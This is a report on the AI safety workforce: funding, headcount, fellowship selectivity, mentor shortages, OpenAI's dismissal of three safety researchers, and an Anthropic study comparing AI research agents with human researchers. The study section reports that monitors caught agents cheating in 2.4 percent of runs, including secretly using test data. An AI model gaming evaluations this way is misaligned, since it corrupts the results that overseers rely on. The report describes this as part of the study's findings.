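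A larger supply of money could make these shortages worse. In PierreChuzeville's main scenario, which is not meant as a forecast, yearly funding jumps from $410 million in 2027 to $6.84 billion in 2028, as AI companies' founders and foundations become able to sell shares. The field can responsibly use only $920 million of the 2028 money. Coefficient Giving alone expects to commit more than that in 2026, so either the model's definition of AI safety is too narrow or funders are already committing money faster than people can use it well.

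Applicants for small grants can still be short of money. In 2026 a new fund called grantmaking.ai had $1 million to distribute and received 581 applications. Its reviewers endorsed 91, but the money covered only 33 projects, at an average of about $30,000 each. Funding the other 58 at the same average would have cost less than $1.8 million, about a thousandth of what funders expected to give that year.

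## How do people enter AI safety work now?

Researchers now usually enter AI safety through a paid fellowship of about three months, supervised by an experienced researcher. The best-known programmes accept about one applicant in twenty. Newcomers are much less likely than in 2005 to be held back by lack of money or fear for their reputations, but the field has too few senior people to train everyone who wants to join. Many of the jobs are at the companies whose products the researchers are supposed to make safe, and AI systems have begun to do some of the work that beginners used to learn on.

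### Headcount

About 1,100 people worked full time at AI safety organisations in September 2025. This estimate covers 70 organisations and research groups doing technical work and 45 working on policy, governance and advocacy. Their staff numbers were estimated largely from their websites.

| Kind of work | 2022 | 2025 | Implied yearly growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical research | 300 | 620 | 27% |
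| Policy, governance and advocacy | 100 | 489 | 70% |
| Total | 400 | 1,109 | 40% |

Some of this growth may reflect a more thorough search in 2025, but the long-run rate is similar. In early 2011 the Singularity Institute had four full-time employees, and FHI hired its first technical safety researcher that year. If ten people did this work full time in 2011, the field has grown by an average of 40 percent a year since.

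The lists omit several Chinese groups and people who work on safety at organisations that do not call themselves safety organisations. They show 10 people at Stuart Russell's centre at Berkeley, which probably had about 18. They also overcount in places, showing 25 people at a Cambridge centre where perhaps only a quarter of the work concerned advanced AI.

Company staff are the hardest to count. The lists give Anthropic 40 technical safety researchers, Google DeepMind 30 and OpenAI 15. Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, a Bloomberg column from March 2026, reports a much higher figure, 373 safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at these three companies and xAI. The companies had declined to give numbers, so the columnist asked the research firm Glass.ai to search LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. Glass.ai defined safety broadly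 and included temporary fellows and people who report software flaws for a reward. Even so, Anthropic said its share, 119, "materially understates" the number of people working to reduce risks. If Glass.ai's figure replaced the companies' entries on both lists, the total would be about 1,400.

### From a course to a fellowship

Many people start with a student group at their university or an introductory course, such as those run by BlueDot Impact. Some then take a technical course such as ARENA before applying for a fellowship. Admission is not guaranteed at any of these steps, and *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* reports that even the courses have far more applicants than places.

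MATS, which began in 2021 and calls itself the largest AI safety fellowship, pairs each fellow with a mentor from a company, nonprofit or government institute. In its summer 2026 programme, fellows received $15,000 for 12 weeks, $12,000 to spend on computing, and free housing and meals. The winter 2027 programme pays $6,400 a month, according to a notice on the EA Forum. Adjusted for inflation, that is almost three times the stipend that a few of the Singularity Institute's visiting fellows received in 2011.

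MATS has become much harder to get into. It accepted 33 percent of applicants in summer 2022, when it first opened applications to everyone, and 4.3 percent in summer 2025. *MATS fellow selection* (2026), an analysis of the programme's application data, describes how MATS chose its summer 2026 fellows from about 2,200 applicants. A language model graded a first screening test and then scored the applications of those who passed. The best 600 or so could apply to individual mentors, who ranked them, and MATS made about 120 offers.

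The same analysis casts doubt on how well MATS can tell applicants apart. In three earlier cohorts, a randomly chosen admitted applicant outscored a randomly chosen rejected one on a standard coding test 70 to 78 percent of the time. But among those admitted, the scores had practically no relation to how highly mentors later rated their work. Everything in the applications together explained 8 to 34 percent of the variation in those ratings, depending on the cohort. The test may be a little better than this suggests, because nobody knows how the people it kept out would have done, but a rejection from MATS is still weak evidence that someone couldn't do the work.

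Applying also takes applicants a lot of time. MATS (2026) told candidates for its autumn programme that an application takes only an hour or two. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, yeedrag (2025) recorded spending 22 hours applying to the previous winter's programme: 4 on the general form, 13 on applications to particular mentors, 2 on the coding test and 3 on a trial task. The application did not lead to an offer. If 2,200 people each spent even 5 hours applying, the total for each cohort would be more than five years of full-time work.

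Those who get in mostly do well. By early 2026 MATS had trained 446 fellows, and it reports that about 80 percent of its alumni work in AI safety and about 10 percent have co-founded organisations, including Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. Ryan Kidd of MATS, who gave the 80 percent figure while raising funds, limits it to people who took part before 2025, so it leaves out the most recent and most crowded years. The programme's alumni survey is a weak check on the figure because, according to *Where do MATS alumni go?*, only 123 people answered and successful alumni were overrepresented. Many fellows would probably have entered the field without MATS, since they were good enough to be chosen from so many applicants.

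Smaller programmes are just as selective. Pivotal typically accepts about 3 percent of applicants, and its 129 alumni have gone to government institutes, AI companies, new organisations and doctoral programmes. It grew from 15 places in 2024 to 38 in 2025, according to a comment on *Should I Apply to a 3.5% Acceptance-Rate Fellowship?*. The commenter guesses that acceptance rates across the field have held steady for about two years because places have increased along with interest.

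Some people take one fellowship after another. ERA's *Our Summer 2026 Fellows* includes a biography of Jazon Szabo, who had a doctorate in AI alignment and had already completed two technical safety fellowships, one of them MATS. A programme that admits him gets an excellent fellow but gives a training place to someone who has already been trained three times.

### Other ways in

AI companies also run their own fellowships. Anthropic's fellowship has produced published research, including the August 2026 study of automated researchers described below. *OpenAI Safety Fellowship* (2026) describes a pilot programme, running from September 2026 to February 2027, that offers outside researchers a stipend, mentoring and computing power, but no access to OpenAI's internal systems.

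A doctorate takes far longer than a fellowship but gives a student several years with one supervisor. In 2014 nearly all AI safety research took place at FHI and MIRI. The 2025 list has at least 14 university groups and centres, including at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Peking University, with about 125 people in total. The number of researchers who list AI governance as an interest on Google Scholar rose from 45 in 2022 to more than 300 in 2025. This is good evidence that professors can now work on safety openly and recruit students to do it. It is weaker evidence that universities are hiring safety researchers, because many of these professors were already established in other areas of computer science when they took up safety. A new PhD graduate whose papers are all about safety may still find it harder to get a job at a university than at a company.

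Independent researchers can live on grants, but the average small grant from BlueDot is worth little more than a month of the MATS stipend. A grant of that size suits someone who wants to finish a paper and apply for jobs, but it doesn't provide a steady income or a supervisor.

Government institutes employed almost no one in AI safety before 2023. According to the lists, Britain's AI Security Institute now has about 75 people and the European AI Office about 50. These employers pay regular salaries, and some provide access to unreleased models, but some posts are open only to citizens or people with a security clearance, and most require living in a particular capital. Between 15 and 20 fellowships prepare people for policy work. Without working in a government office, it is hard to learn much of what that work requires, such as which agency can do what and when a proposal has a chance.

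Safety teams at AI companies distinguish between research and implementation, according to 23 interviews that MATS conducted in late 2025 with hiring managers, research leaders and funders. Researchers test new safety methods. Implementers build those methods into products without making the model worse at coding or following instructions. Companies mostly choose implementers from their own engineers, so an outsider who wants to do this work may have to join as an ordinary engineer first.

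### What 80,000 Hours recommends

The careers charity 80,000 Hours has done more than most to publicize AI safety work. Its *AI safety technical research* argues that this research may be the highest-impact career for someone suited to it, while admitting that the charity could be wrong about the danger. It warns that the jobs can be very hard to get and that most people will need to build skills and credentials first, though the charity has seen exceptional people move from other quantitative fields in less than a year. Its *AI safety researcher career review* also recommends engineering to people who do not want to be research scientists, and suggests that some join AI teams that do not work on safety, where they could encourage concern for it. But someone who takes such a job will spend most of the week making AI more capable.

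The latest advice from 80,000 Hours is more urgent. On 30 November 2026 it published an article subtitled "Spend 2027 working on AI safety", five days after one on seven projects that millions of people could help with. Advice to spend years building skills makes less sense if the important decisions are only a year or two away. But readers who try to move into AI safety in 2027 will face the same 3 to 5 percent acceptance rates as everyone else, so the article on the seven projects may be more useful to most people.

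### Too many juniors, too few mentors

Fellowship programs expect to produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026, about twice the field's 2025 headcount of 1,100. If the field kept growing by 40 percent a year, it would add about 440 jobs, or one for every five graduates. The odds are better than that, because some graduates take several fellowships, some already have jobs, and the headcount is an undercount. Even if these factors tripled the odds, two in five graduates would have to look for work outside the field.

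Employers told MATS that they were short of people who could supervise. A senior researcher can guide only a few beginners well, so organisations hire people who need little guidance, even when they have money for more staff. Their small size makes this worse, because the average technical group had about nine people in 2025, and a group that small may have only one or two who can train others.

Mentors are scarce partly because fellowships are selective. MATS accepted every mentor who applied in summer 2022 but only 27 percent for winter 2026, and some fellowships leave places empty rather than lower their standards for fellows. Being selective about mentors may be wise, since a bad one can waste three months of a good fellow's time. But experienced managers can learn to supervise research without being outstanding researchers, and the field has recruited few of them. In *New talent is coming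 to AI safety*, 13 people with an average of 15 years' experience in fields such as law, technology and operations called moving into AI safety the most complicated career change they had made.

People who keep organisations running also have fewer ways into the field. Fellowships mostly select for research ability, although a head of operations who can manage growth may allow an organisation to hire several more researchers. Vacancies for these generalist roles can attract hundreds of applicants and still go unfilled, because employers want someone with both professional experience and detailed knowledge of AI safety. MATS added a track for founders and field-builders in autumn 2026.

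Personal connections still matter, for somewhat different reasons than in 2010. Employers told MATS that the best evidence about a candidate is having worked with them, followed by a recommendation from a safety researcher the employer trusts. They give little weight to ordinary academic references, because professors tend to praise all their students. A fellowship gives an outsider a chance to earn a useful recommendation, which was much harder when newcomers had to find a few mailing lists and a conference. But connections also help people get into fellowships, where a reference from an AI safety organisation counts for more than any other kind.

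### The dismissals at OpenAI

Someone who joins a company's safety team depends on that company for salary, computing power and access to its models. In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in that July, and Korbak was the main technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator OpenAI had called in. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that the dismissals became public on 1 October and that the three published a letter a week later.

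OpenAI said it had found violations of clear rules on handling sensitive information. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a report from the Wall Street Journal, gives the fullest account. On 1 September, a news site described a technique in OpenAI's Astra model that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI's investigators looked for the source of the leak and named Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher at Redwood Research who had also worked on METR's inquiry. They asked to see the three employees' messages to him on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, and found that some had set their messages to disappear. OpenAI said it had not approved the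 use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company, and Greenblatt denies leaking any to the press. Balesni said he had permission to discuss a proposal with Greenblatt and had first removed OpenAI's secrets from it. The proposal was that companies should avoid designs that hide a model's reasoning. Korbak said he was told, only verbally, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Wang said she was told she was fired for repeatedly opening an executive's email. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked. She also said that when she opened a sensitive message by mistake, she reported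 it herself. OpenAI said it had no problem with the access itself.

Outsiders cannot settle this, because OpenAI has not published its evidence and the rest may have been in the disappearing messages. The timing fits both accounts, since the dismissals followed both a leak and months of argument about how much outsiders should see. In OpenAI's favour, it had tolerated a good deal of public criticism. Zvi, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, quotes an earlier post in which Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy to be allowed to say so. But a company that wanted its staff to keep talking to auditors had good reason to tell these three in writing which rule they had broken. Zvi also points out that OpenAI may have legal reasons for saying so little.

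The letter asked OpenAI to keep its promise to place outside auditors in the company, preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and state clearly how employees may work with outside groups. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with the recommendations. Later in October it announced that it had run a pilot with researchers from METR and Redwood, though METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings it could share. Anthropic agreed to give METR's staff nearly the same access as employees, except to information such as the design of its models.

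OpenAI had earlier disputes with safety staff. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* counted eight safety-minded people who left the company in early 2024, two of them reportedly dismissed over alleged leaks. Jan Leike, who had led a team promised a fifth of OpenAI's computing power, said the team had been "struggling for compute". Daniel Kokotajlo gave up shares in the company so he could criticise it. Researchers at independent organisations can speak more freely but usually see less of the companies' work. A newcomer choosing between the two kinds of employer should ask each what staff may tell outsiders.

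### Competing with automated researchers

In August 2026 Anthropic tested how well AI agents could do one part of a safety researcher's job. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) covers ten faults that tests can already measure, such as deception and agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs. Five agents worked in parallel on each fault for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the research literature, proposed a way to retrain a small model, trained it for about half an hour, saw the score and tried again.

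Each test measured how much of the gap between the original model's result and a perfect one a new method closed, and the method's score was the geometric mean over three to five tests. A method that closed 80, 50 and 20 percent of the gap on three tests scored 43 percent. One that closed 80 percent on two tests and nothing on the third scored zero, so an agent could not win by fixing only the easiest version of a problem. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had never seen, and on larger models.

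For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety each spent up to eight hours developing an idea. Their ideas covered seven of the ten faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Giving agents a human idea to start from did not improve their results.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest was uneven. The researchers could not see their results and revise, while the agents' winning score was the best of about 150 attempts and so partly luck. An agent cost about $4 an hour, excluding the computers that trained the models, and a researcher cost $150. But five agents running for 48 hours cost $960, not much less than the $1,200 for one researcher's eight hours. The agents' advantage was that they tested about 150 methods for that money, while a researcher produced one untested idea. The agents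 also needed watching, since monitors caught cheating in 2.4 percent of 1,601 runs, including attempts to use test data secretly.

The researchers who ran the study, not the agents, picked the ten faults in advance, and each agent's briefing named its fault and the tests that would score the agent's work. The researchers picked measurable faults partly because automation is riskier when success depends on the judgement of people, who may miss an agent's errors. Chen and colleagues suggest that people choose or build the tests, agents search for promising methods, and people refine the best ones.

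The employers MATS interviewed expected something similar. They thought demand for junior people who mainly run experiments would fall within two to five years, and that judgement about what to study would become more valuable. Experienced engineers already got more out of AI tools because they noticed badly designed code that beginners accepted. MATS had not checked the accuracy of the forecasts in its previous report, from 2024, so these newer ones are informed guesses.

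If they are right, beginners have a problem that more fellowships cannot solve. Researchers have usually learned judgement by running other people's experiments for a few years and seeing which ones failed. An organisation that gives those experiments to AI agents saves its senior staff time now, but trains nobody to replace them. Most employers in the interviews still preferred to hire people who could run experiments quickly, even though they expected that within two years they would need people who could start new lines of research.
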